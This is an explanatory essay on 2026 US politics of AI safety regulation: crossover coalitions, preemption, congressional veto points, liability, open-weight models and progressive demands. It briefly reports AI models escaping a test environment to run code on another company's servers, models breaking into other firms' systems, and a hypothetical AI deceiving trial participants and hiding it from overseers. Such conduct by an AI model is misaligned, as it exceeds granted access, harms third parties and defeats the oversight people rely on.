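# Left-right coalitions on AI safety regulation and the lessons of the 1990s encryption fight

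## The measures, the groups and how a US law is blocked

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a populist conservative and former White House adviser to Donald Trump, spoke one after the other at a Washington summit on 15 September 2026. Both called for tighter control of artificial intelligence. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause the most advanced work, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology (Curi, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Axios, 2026).

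AI safety regulation means legal rules intended to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Most of the US debate concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and the handful of companies that build them. Support and opposition cross party lines, as they did in the crypto wars, the political and legal fight of the 1990s over government control of strong encryption. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but several states have passed laws on frontier models. People who agree about one rule often disagree about the next, so it makes little sense to ask who is "for regulation" in general.

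### The measures in dispute

Most of the fighting is over eight measures.

- Disclosure and incident reporting rules make a developer publish what its model can do and what risks it has found, and tell the authorities when something goes dangerously wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, a violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors.
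- Independent testing makes a developer submit its models to examiners it does not control. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official license those examiners.
- A duty of care makes a developer take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. The law does not spell out the steps, so a court or regulator may have to decide afterwards whether the developer did enough.
- A power to block releases lets officials stop a company from putting out a model they judge unsafe. Senate negotiators wanted both this power and a duty of care in a draft that Stan described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A neighbouring idea, in a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
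- Chip export controls forbid chip makers to sell their most advanced AI processors to certain countries, above all China, without a government licence.
- Limits on open-weight models restrict the publication of a model's trained parameters, which anyone could otherwise download and run. A developer might have to keep the weights private, or pass tests before releasing them. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
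- A ban on superintelligence would make companies stop trying to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, gathered signatures for a prohibition from Bannon and from Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.
- Preemption binds the states instead of the companies. A federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, and state legislators have to leave the subject alone.

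Much of the bargaining is over preemption, the constitutional principle that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can set minimum rules that states may add to, or it can bar states from regulating a subject at all. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act that falls in between. It combines federal duties on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowers with a three-year limit on state rules, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The limit would cover state laws on developing a model but not laws on using or deploying one, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. California, for instance, would lose its requirement that developers post summaries of their training data.

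Many in the industry favour preemption to avoid complying with a patchwork of state laws, and Trump's officials favour it to promote innovation. Activists on the left and the right want far-reaching state rules, and Chip Roy, a staunchly conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", as recounted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Preemption could override laws that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

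### The groups

Libertarians object to state power over private conduct and want few, light rules. Londono (2026) makes that case in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Decentralists want technical power spread widely, and they distrust both corporate and state control. They would object to a licensing rule that only the largest firms could afford to follow, because it would give more control to both the state and those firms.

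Progressives tend to treat AI as a problem of corporate power, jobs and prices. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices and wages, according to SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. Populist and religious conservatives are also hostile to large technology firms, and they fear for children, family life and faith. Their rivals in the Republican coalition are the tech right, a group of investors, founders and officials who want fast development and few rules. It includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser.

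Security conservatives judge a rule by its effect on the contest with China, and they usually want strict chip controls. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen doubts that China hawks form a coherent group, because nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China" and people use the phrase to promote opposite policies. Safety advocates say the US can do this by denying China advanced chips, while the tech right says it can do so by selling chips freely, which would entrench American technology abroad.

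Safety advocates fear above all that advanced systems will escape human control or help someone commit mass harm, and they want binding rules. It is hard to assign AI companies a single position. In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to rein in work on the most advanced systems and urged policymakers to require transparency and encourage outside audits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, as Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. Bannon accused the AI chiefs of wanting the public to carry the risk while they kept the gains.

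### Why left and right do not sort them

In May 2024, Mehlman and Perault described the field as divided between optimists and sceptics about regulation. That division is still somewhat useful, since it groups Sanders with Bannon and Andreessen with the Cato Institute, but it doesn't show that people who want rules can want incompatible ones.

The political scientist Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, offers a 2026 account that starts further back. In 1960, he argues, the line between the parties was mostly economic, labour against capital. Over the following decades cultural questions turned it, and by 2024 education predicted better than income or religion which side of it a voter stood on. Saunders then draws attitudes to AI as a second line, at right angles to the party line, which gives four camps:

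| | Sceptical of AI | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and allies | Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, labour unions | Reid Hoffman, Gavin Newsom, Alex Bores |
| Republicans and allies | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, JD Vance, Elon Musk |

He leaves libertarians outside the grid because they belong to neither party. He also says that the grid sorts politicians, donors and policy staff, and that voters may not divide the same way. His most useful observation is that the two sceptical camps in the left-hand column blame the same culprit but propose different remedies. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, fought corporate mergers, while Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has attacked Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

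The grid works less well for its right-hand column, though. Saunders counts Bores, a New York Democrat, among the party's friends of AI, yet SAN calls him an AI-safety advocate and reports that a pro-AI political fund spent roughly $8 million to defeat him. Newsom, the governor of California, signed one of the state frontier laws that preemption threatens. Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Liking AI evidently does not determine a person's view on testing it, so the specific measure under debate probably predicts alliances better than general attitudes toward AI do.

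Politicians' positions on AI also depend on where they serve and which office they hold. GMF's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*, an account of a study tour by members of the European Parliament, describes Democratic governors in Michigan and Pennsylvania seeking AI investment while Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for moratoriums on data centres. It also reports that many federal lawmakers argue for preemption, while many state lawmakers, including those of the same party, want to keep their autonomy.

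Sanders and Bannon also disagree about who should hold the power. Sanders wants Congress to legislate. Bannon thinks legislation will take too long and would rather have the president act. In May 2026 he joined more than 60 Trump allies in a letter asking for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems before release. Progressives who want independent testing might well hesitate to put Trump in charge of it.

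### Blocking and enacting coalitions

Groups form a blocking coalition when they unite to stop a measure without agreeing on what should replace it, and an enacting coalition when they agree on a text and have the votes to make it law. The alliances that look most impressive in AI politics are often blocking coalitions.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. Justen lists Bannon, Hawley and the Republican senator Rand Paul among its opponents, alongside Sanders and Warren. They did not have to agree on whether or how states should regulate AI. One opponent could want strict rules on frontier models, another could care only about protecting children, and a third could object to the federal government telling states what to do.

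Shared statements of principle commit their signatories to similarly little. The teachers' union AFT, the progressive group Public Citizen, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Congress of Christian Leaders all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. The declaration calls for protecting human agency and holding companies accountable, which signatories can each interpret as support for their preferred remedy.

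A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), comes closer to something Congress could enact. Its signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, groups that do not usually work together. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. These requests are fairly definite, but the letter leaves open which agency would write the standards, which companies they would cover and what the penalties would be. A coalition that wants to pass a law has to settle all of that before Congress can vote.

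### The veto points

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which somebody can stop a bill. The first is the committee stage. Leaders send each new bill to the committees that cover its subject, and if a chair never schedules a vote, the bill usually goes no further. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills also expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors of unfinished bills will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

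A bill that leaves committee needs a majority on the House floor. In the Senate, it generally needs 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote, because a minority can refuse to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. This means 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Budget bills on spending and taxes can pass with 51 votes under a procedure called reconciliation, but the procedure strictly limits what they can contain, and a rule on model testing would be hard to include.

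Both chambers must then pass the same text. Reconciling a House AI bill built on disclosure and outside testing with a Senate draft that includes a duty of care and a power to block releases would be hard. The president can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

The elections of November 2026 changed who controls these stages. Democrats won both chambers (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026) and take them over in January 2027, while Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. Democratic chairs will decide which bills get hearings, and they can compel executives to testify. Trahan plans bills on independent testing and on liability, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne (*Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Democratic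 control is enough to get a bill through committee and the House, but the votes it needs after that are harder to find.

*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) puts Senate Democrats four votes short of 60, with 56 seats, and gives an Associated Press estimate that the party would finish with about 255 House seats. Even if every Democrat backs a safety bill, they need four Republican senators to end debate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House. Either 34 senators or 146 House members can sustain a veto.

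Some Democrats would like to abolish the filibuster, which the Senate majority could do with 51 votes. Chuck Schumer, their leader, has not committed either way. Abolishing it might make little difference to AI rules that Trump opposes, since he could still veto them. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) makes the same point about the party's legislation in general, arguing that even sweeping changes to the rule could achieve little before 2029.

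A federal safety law in the next two years therefore needs either many Republican votes or Trump's consent and a few Republican votes. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Londono sees the veto as an opportunity, because it pushes Congress towards a light-touch law that the president might accept. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He also said Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, which is harder for a president to veto. Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed.

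The same obstacles also make it hard for Congress to preempt state laws, which favours supporters of regulation. If Congress passes nothing, the laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in force, and other states can add their own. People who want no rules at all can therefore block a federal safety bill and still be subject to California's laws.

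## Libertarians and decentralists

Libertarians and decentralists tend to oppose the same AI bills, and many people are both, but the two groups differ over private power. If one firm supplied nine-tenths of the world's AI because customers liked its product best, decentralists would want something done about it, while many libertarians would see nothing wrong.

### General law and the limits of foresight

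Libertarians argue that lawmakers cannot foresee how a technology will develop, and so should rely on the general law that already covers injury, fraud and broken contracts. The legal scholar Dickinson (2026) makes this argument at length in *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the Harvard Journal on Legislation. In his account, people repeatedly marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. When passenger elevators spread in the nineteenth century, courts mostly applied the ordinary rule that whoever builds or runs a machine must take reasonable care. Legislatures soon added statutes on ropes, brakes and operators. A 1901 Minnesota statute required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and Dickinson supposes that it pleased the operators' union.

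His next argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. To write a good rule in advance, a lawmaker needs scientific knowledge, such as how a self-driving car's sensors work, which is hard to get but obtainable. The lawmaker also needs to know how much risk each person will accept, what people would trade for convenience, and how local roads and weather change the answer. This second kind of knowledge is scattered among many people, and some of it doesn't exist until they make their choices, so better data cannot supply it. A legislature that acts anyway is writing a guess into law. Agencies then find the guess hard to revise because each new rule has to pass through many procedures and survive many lawsuits, a problem legal scholars call ossification.

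The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is probably Dickinson's best example. Congress passed it in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into government systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically every machine connected to the internet. Once people used computers all day at work, a plausible reading of the act made it a crime to check personal email at work if the employer's policy forbade it. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021.

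Dickinson's alternative is the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. It includes tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. He applies it to chatbots that generate false statements about real people. The activist Robby Starbuck, for example, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that Meta's chatbot had done this to him. Defamation law has never required that the defendant compose the false words. A developer is liable if careless design produced them, or if it kept publishing them after learning they were false.

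Accidents in which nobody can find the error are harder. A self-driving truck might plough into a traffic jam because its neural network took stopped cars for scenery, and no engineer may be able to say why. Dickinson offers courts a menu:

- They can leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance.
- They can presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. That doctrine helped drivers who sued Toyota over sudden acceleration, although their expert could not identify a precise software bug.
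- They can hold the maker liable without any proof of fault, which lawyers call strict liability.
- They can compare the AI with everyone else who does the same task, human or machine, and find it reasonable if it causes less harm than their weighted average.

Among the measures before Congress, a duty of care looks most like this kind of law, since it leaves the details to the courts. Dickinson prefers such flexible standards to precise rules when facts change quickly. He would probably still ask why Congress should enact a duty that negligence law already imposes. He lists Colorado's 2024 AI act, which contains a duty of reasonable care, among the laws that legislators may not have known enough to write.

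Scholars with quite different aims also accept that lawmakers have limited foresight. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) holds that rules set in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system. But it finds a gap in liability law, because people injured by AI struggle to obtain evidence and prove their case. Limited foresight is a good reason to care about remedies after the fact, though it doesn't show that the existing ones are good enough, because a lawmaker who cannot predict the harms also cannot predict that courts will be able to repair them.

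### What rules cost

Levine (2025) makes the economic half of the case in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the Cato Institute. An opportunity cost is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. Levine argues that the short-run cost of a rule is the money spent administering it plus the output it prevents, and that the long-run cost is all the products that never get made because of it. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses in every industry. A rule about one use, such as faking pornographic images of real people, therefore has little effect elsewhere, whereas a rule about the model itself affects everything anyone might build on it.

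Levine therefore worries most about laws like Colorado's, which require developers to identify and reduce possible harms beforehand. He prefers Utah's, which clarifies how existing law applies to AI and lets companies seek temporary relief from particular rules while officials watch what happens.

He also expects compliance costs to fall hardest on newcomers. Start-ups and open-source developers mostly lack the lawyers and compliance staff that large companies already employ. Dickinson gives the example of Mississippi's requirement that social media platforms verify users' ages. In response, Bluesky, a small rival of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, a network that volunteers and small groups run on their own servers, said it lacked the means to comply. Decentralists care about this burden on small competitors at least as much as libertarians do. Large firms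 may welcome such rules, and the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" describes their alliance with people who want the rules on principle.

Levine's evidence on the size of these costs is weaker than his reasoning. He compares the United States with the European Union, where he thinks cautious regulation has held technology back. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and American start-ups attracted 165% more venture capital in 2023. But America's technology giants were already dominant when Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018, and the two economies differ in many ways besides regulation. No one can count the products or the disasters that a rule prevented. The argument about newcomers also applies less to state laws on frontier models, which concern a few very large developers.

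Libertarians also object that limits on publishing software are limits on speech, an argument lawyers made in the encryption cases of the 1990s. A developer who releases a model's weights publishes a file of numbers, and libertarians see needing official permission first as like needing a license for a printing press. They fear for more familiar kinds of expression too. Levine notes that Louisiana's governor vetoed a bill on political deepfakes over free speech concerns, and Dickinson worries that satirists will withhold parodies for fear of a lawsuit. These objections weigh heavily against a ban on releasing weights, but much less against a duty to report dangerous incidents, which leaves developers free to publish what they like.

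### Harms that nobody can pay for

Safety advocates can object to relying on lawsuits because the threat of one makes a company careful only up to the amount it can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that an injurer is "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, and no payment could compensate the people who died. Dickinson wants the law to hold innovators accountable for "compensable harm", but he offers no solution for harm that money cannot compensate.

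Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, agrees that no court could enforce a judgment after a true catastrophe, and proposes making developers pay for near misses instead. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking part and hides this from its overseers, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation would come to $10 million. If the jury also found that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would add this as punitive damages, giving each participant another $20 million. A developer that expected such verdicts would have a reason to avoid the risk, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself.

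In this example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil admits that courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness. The jury would also have to put a number on a catastrophe that did not happen. He replies, reasonably, that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence, since by the time of a trial a particular system has failed in a particular way.

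He would also require developers of potentially dangerous systems to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the systems' capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor set aside enough capital could not deploy its system. A Lawfare contributor suggests also making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what any one of them can pay, which would give them a reason to watch each other. Libertarians may like having competing private insurers, instead of officials, decide what is too dangerous. But compulsory insurance works much like a licence, and rich companies can buy it more easily.

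The proposal has gaps, several of which Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*. It fails if a catastrophe comes with no serious accident or near miss before it. It may not reach a foreign developer with no assets in the country where people were hurt, and it does little to restrain governments. Weil also wants legislatures to write these liability rules ahead of time, because he thinks courts may move too slowly. So the best reply to the safety objection requires a new law about AI, which Dickinson hoped to avoid.

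Lawsuits also depend on information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not fully publish how they manage risk. Libertarians who want to rely on tort law have a decent reason to support some disclosure rules, since plaintiffs cannot use records they have not seen to prove carelessness.

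### From the cypherpunks to open weights

Decentralists trace much of their thinking to the cypherpunks, programmers and activists who began in the early 1990s to spread strong encryption as a defence of individual freedom. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, recounts the later history in his essay *Against choosing your political allegiances based on who is "pro-crypto"* (2024). He recalls that the fight in the 2000s was over copyright, and that file-sharing networks were among the main weapons. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, observed that governments could easily shut down a centrally controlled network such as Napster, while networks in which users connect directly to one another seemed to be holding out. These networks have no central operator that a government can order to shut them down.

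Buterin extends this to what he calls freedom and privacy of thought. People increasingly think with the help of AI, and if the AI runs on a few companies' servers, those companies can read the thoughts and slant the answers. He prefers smaller models that run on people's own devices. He adds that this is safer, because small models can do less and behave more like tools than independent agents.

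Buterin separates decentralisation from acceleration, the wish to develop AI as fast as possible. When he polled people online about which mattered more to them in AI, more chose decentralisation. A decentralist need not support the enormous data centres that the tech right wants. Buterin advises voters to look up how a politician acted when freedom and corporate interests conflicted, as in the copyright wars.

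Open-weight models fit this outlook because anyone with the right hardware can run one without its developer's permission. Their defenders also cite security. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a market-liberal critique of US policy, Stout (2026) points out that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices from attack. Free models that run locally might be able to spot fraudulent emails and review logs on that scale.

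Both sides could cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its models had escaped their test environment and run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) relays a claim by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, that an open-weight model helped contain the intrusion while a closed one blocked essential forensic work. Huang is not a neutral source, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Still, the episode illustrates the case for inspection, because Hugging Face's chief executive had to ask OpenAI in public for the records of what its models had done. Outsiders can run and study an open-weight model themselves, although they may still know little about how its developer trained it.

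Open weights do not always distribute power widely. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published that same month, has 2.8 trillion parameters. One hobbyist complained that it would not run on a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, and another estimated that a suitable machine would cost around $500,000. Moonshot's licence also requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with it. Latent Space relays a report of a much smaller open model running on a ten-year-old server with no graphics chip, which is closer to what Buterin had in mind. Publishing a model like K3 mostly helps companies that compete with the big laboratories, and helps households only indirectly.

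State of the Future's *The Once and Future Kimi* (2026) describes open-source software as the "cypherpunk commons", a form of insurance against concentrated power, and notes that China is now its biggest sponsor at the frontier. Decentralists who distrust every state now depend quite heavily on the Chinese state for free models.

### Do open weights slow investment?

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights by the 27th, as promised. The day after the announcement, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works for OpenAI, responded in a post on X, which onusoz (2026) copied in full. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter companies from investing in AI, and wondered why people who wanted faster progress were so pleased with them. He thought that if such models dominated, the result would probably be "full AI communism", with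 the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. He wrote that while he was in government, supposed accelerationists had lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models and give them away.

Stout replies that "a commodity is not communism", since private companies and volunteers supply plenty of free software. Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows, and businesses then built Android and much of cloud computing on it. He also thinks Ball contradicts himself. A free model that trails the best one is a threat only if customers won't pay extra for the best, and in that case the best model was not worth the extra.

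That is a bit hasty. A laboratory needs time to earn back what it spent on a model, and customers may value the best model highly but pay for it only until a free one catches up. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a researcher who builds open models estimates that free models, once six to nine months behind, now trail by perhaps three to five. He thinks Ball is right about investment, because strong free models cut the laboratories' profit margins, which leaves them less to reinvest and makes investors value them less. But he welcomes the result because cheaper models spread through the economy, no single company controls the technology, and society gets more time to deal with new capabilities.

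The market evidence is limited. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the release contributed to a sell-off in technology stocks, with the Nasdaq falling 1.4% in a day. But the sell-off had other causes, and a fall in share prices doesn't show that companies cut spending. A popular open model may also create demand for more data centres. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscriptions within days. Ball is probably right about the direction of the effect on frontier laboratories, but nobody in this exchange measured its size. His argument that this effect leads to state ownership is much weaker, because so much free software already exists without state ownership.

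If open weights do slow the most advanced work, safety advocates who want a slowdown have a reason to support them, and people who want faster progress have a reason to restrict them. Slowing down this way would have serious drawbacks, though.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

If a company discovers that its closed model can help people build weapons, it can change the model, restrict who uses it or switch it off. Once a company has published a model's weights, none of these measures works, and users can remove its safeguards. Nakamoto admired the fact that no authority can shut down a decentralised network, but that same feature is a reason to worry about published weights.

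Not all decentralists deny this. Interconnects argues that the risks of current models are exaggerated, and that even Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that caused alarm over its hacking ability, would have done fairly minor harm as an open model. But it also expects far stronger models. It describes a gap of several months between the most capable closed models and comparable open ones as "an incredibly safe equilibrium", because the gap gives people time to repair weak points. Ball, on the other side, agrees that models at K3's level make the world only a little more dangerous, and thinks later ones will pose a greater danger.

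They usually argue that a ban on publishing models would not work, because other countries would go on publishing them and American defenders would be left with restricted tools while attackers abroad used unrestricted ones. Stout adds that closed laboratories should show they can keep their own models inside a test environment before they ask the government to restrict everyone else's. These are good arguments against a national ban, but they do not show that publishing the next, more dangerous model is safe, and each developer still has to decide whether to publish it.

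Relying on a delay works less well as open models improve, because the delay shrinks. Three months is very little time to patch the world's software, let alone prepare for a biological weapon. Interconnects acknowledges this and calls for the government to build up its own ability to evaluate models quickly. Buterin's small models avoid the problem for now, but small models can eventually do what only large ones could do before.

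Liability would not cover every harm from open models either. Weil thinks a court might hold a developer responsible if terrorists used a modified version of its open model. It could hardly do so if the published weights merely helped rivals catch up, and this frightened a competitor into releasing something unsafe. He therefore accepts that some direct regulation of open models may be justified, although he wants to rely mainly on tort law elsewhere.

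### Where the two camps part

Libertarians disagree about preemption with one another as well as with decentralists. One side wants a free national market. Levine notes that the Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, so it could set a single standard for auditing AI. He also complains of a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies build their products to suit California because its market is so large, and smaller states end up with rules they did not choose. The other side holds to an old libertarian belief in limited federal power, which lets states try different policies and people compare the results. Levine himself calls this a blessing as well as a curse. Senator Rand Paul opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

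Decentralists have some reason to side with the states, since fifty legislatures are harder to capture than one, but Mississippi's age-verification law hurt the kind of small and decentralised services they want to protect. They would probably judge a federal preemption bill by what replaced the state rules. A federal licence that only large companies could obtain would be worse for them than California's disclosure law, but a federal rule that left small developers alone might be better.

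State courts make most tort law, so a clause that displaced state law too broadly could also bar the lawsuits that Dickinson wants to rely on. Libertarians who favour both preemption and the common law therefore need the bill to exempt ordinary tort claims.

The camps differ more clearly over rules that bind only the largest laboratories. Some decentralists can accept these, since the rules burden the companies whose power they fear and leave small developers alone. A libertarian objects to the coercion whatever the size of the company, and expects the rules to reach more companies over time, as the 1986 hacking statute grew from a narrow target. K3 complicates the decentralists' position, because a rule aimed at the most capable models would now cover an open one. Anthropic, which declined to sign an open letter supporting open models, says it has never sought to ban them and wants mandatory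 safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A decentralist could accept that if independent examiners ran the tests and small developers could afford them. If the big laboratories wrote the tests, the requirement would look like a way to shut out competitors.

Libertarians most firmly oppose state orders against particular firms, even when officials cite safety or national security. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by copying the outputs of an Anthropic model on a huge scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions and export restrictions. Ball and Interconnects both doubted that copying could explain K3's quality. Stout's objection holds even if the accusation was true, because the misconduct would then be fraudulent access to an American company's service, which that company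 is best placed to detect. He wants the laboratories to secure their own services, and he notes that restricting exports to Moonshot would not stop an American from downloading a free file. An attempt to ban the file itself under emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Ball expected the administration to take a quieter route. Agencies could issue advisories, which "needn't be that well justified", about possible hidden flaws in Chinese models until banks and other regulated businesses stopped using them. A decentralist would object that this leaves the market to a few American laboratories. Dickinson complains that officials can use this kind of informal guidance to change how people behave without going through the rulemaking process, and so without answering to the public.

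## Progressives and organised labour

Progressives worry about companies that wield power without answering to the public, much as libertarians worry about officials who do. They think that a few firms are gaining control over work, wages and public life, and that only a public authority with legal powers can restrain them. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call this concentration of wealth and power society's greatest risk.

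### Why promises are not enough

Progressives contrast what AI companies promised with what they later did. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, cites SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against the bill. Anthropic opposed it at first, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote that the bill could hurt California's innovation economy, and Newsom vetoed it.

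AI Now argues that this fight taught industry and its allies to present regulation as the opposite of innovation. Trump then described rules as a way to lose a race with China, and subsidising the industry came to look like the government's proper job. This argument concerns rhetoric, so it cannot settle whether a particular rule slows innovation, and Levine's points about cost still need an answer. But it gives progressives a reason to be wary when heads of AI companies endorse regulation, as several did again in September 2026.

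Another weakness of voluntary pledges is that each company decides for itself whether its models are dangerous enough for the pledge to apply. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work on models that they could not make safe. All three later admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and the office complains that none has taken "meaningful steps" to honour its promise. The companies might reply that their models have not reached the danger level they had in mind. Progressives therefore want a regulator to decide when a model has reached that level.

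In August 2026, Greg Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding that OpenAI and Anthropic provide information about the break-ins. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Casar said executives left most of his questions unanswered.

### What progressives and unions ask for

Unions want a say in how employers use AI. Striking actors and screenwriters demanded in 2023 that studios not use it to undermine their jobs. Labour's allies in California backed the No Robo Bosses Act, a bill to stop employers from leaving decisions such as dismissal to software alone. Casar's bill, the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, would ban the use of personal data to set individual prices and wages. He cited Delta Air Lines as a company that already used data this way, which the airline disputed, SAN reported.

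Progressives and libertarians who rely on tort law both want injured people to be able to sue. AI Now attacks SB 813, a California bill that would have let developers certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Limits on data centres have the broadest local support. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, citing Data Center Watch, reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Brookings treats the buildings as a proxy for AI, because people can see them and fight them. Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026) aims to turn this anger into support for publicly owned electricity.

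Stopping data-centre construction is a blunt safety measure. It may slow the whole industry, but it doesn't make anyone test a model, and a company can still train a dangerous one in the data centres it already has. Schneier and Sanders welcome the protests but worry that they distract people from the companies' wider political and financial power.

### Powerful or overhyped?

The left disagrees about how capable AI is. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans accuses left-wing intellectuals of dismissing a technology they dislike. He finds the same idea, that a language model only predicts which word is likely to come next and understands nothing, in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *n+1* and the work of the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Much of this view goes back to the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors,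 who in 2021 described such models as "stochastic parrots".

Kagan-Kans replies that one can learn little about what something can do from a simple description of how it works. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, yet it warms the planet. To predict text well across millions of different cases, a model may have to build some representation of the world the text describes. Beyond plain prediction, developers now also train models to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems in steps.

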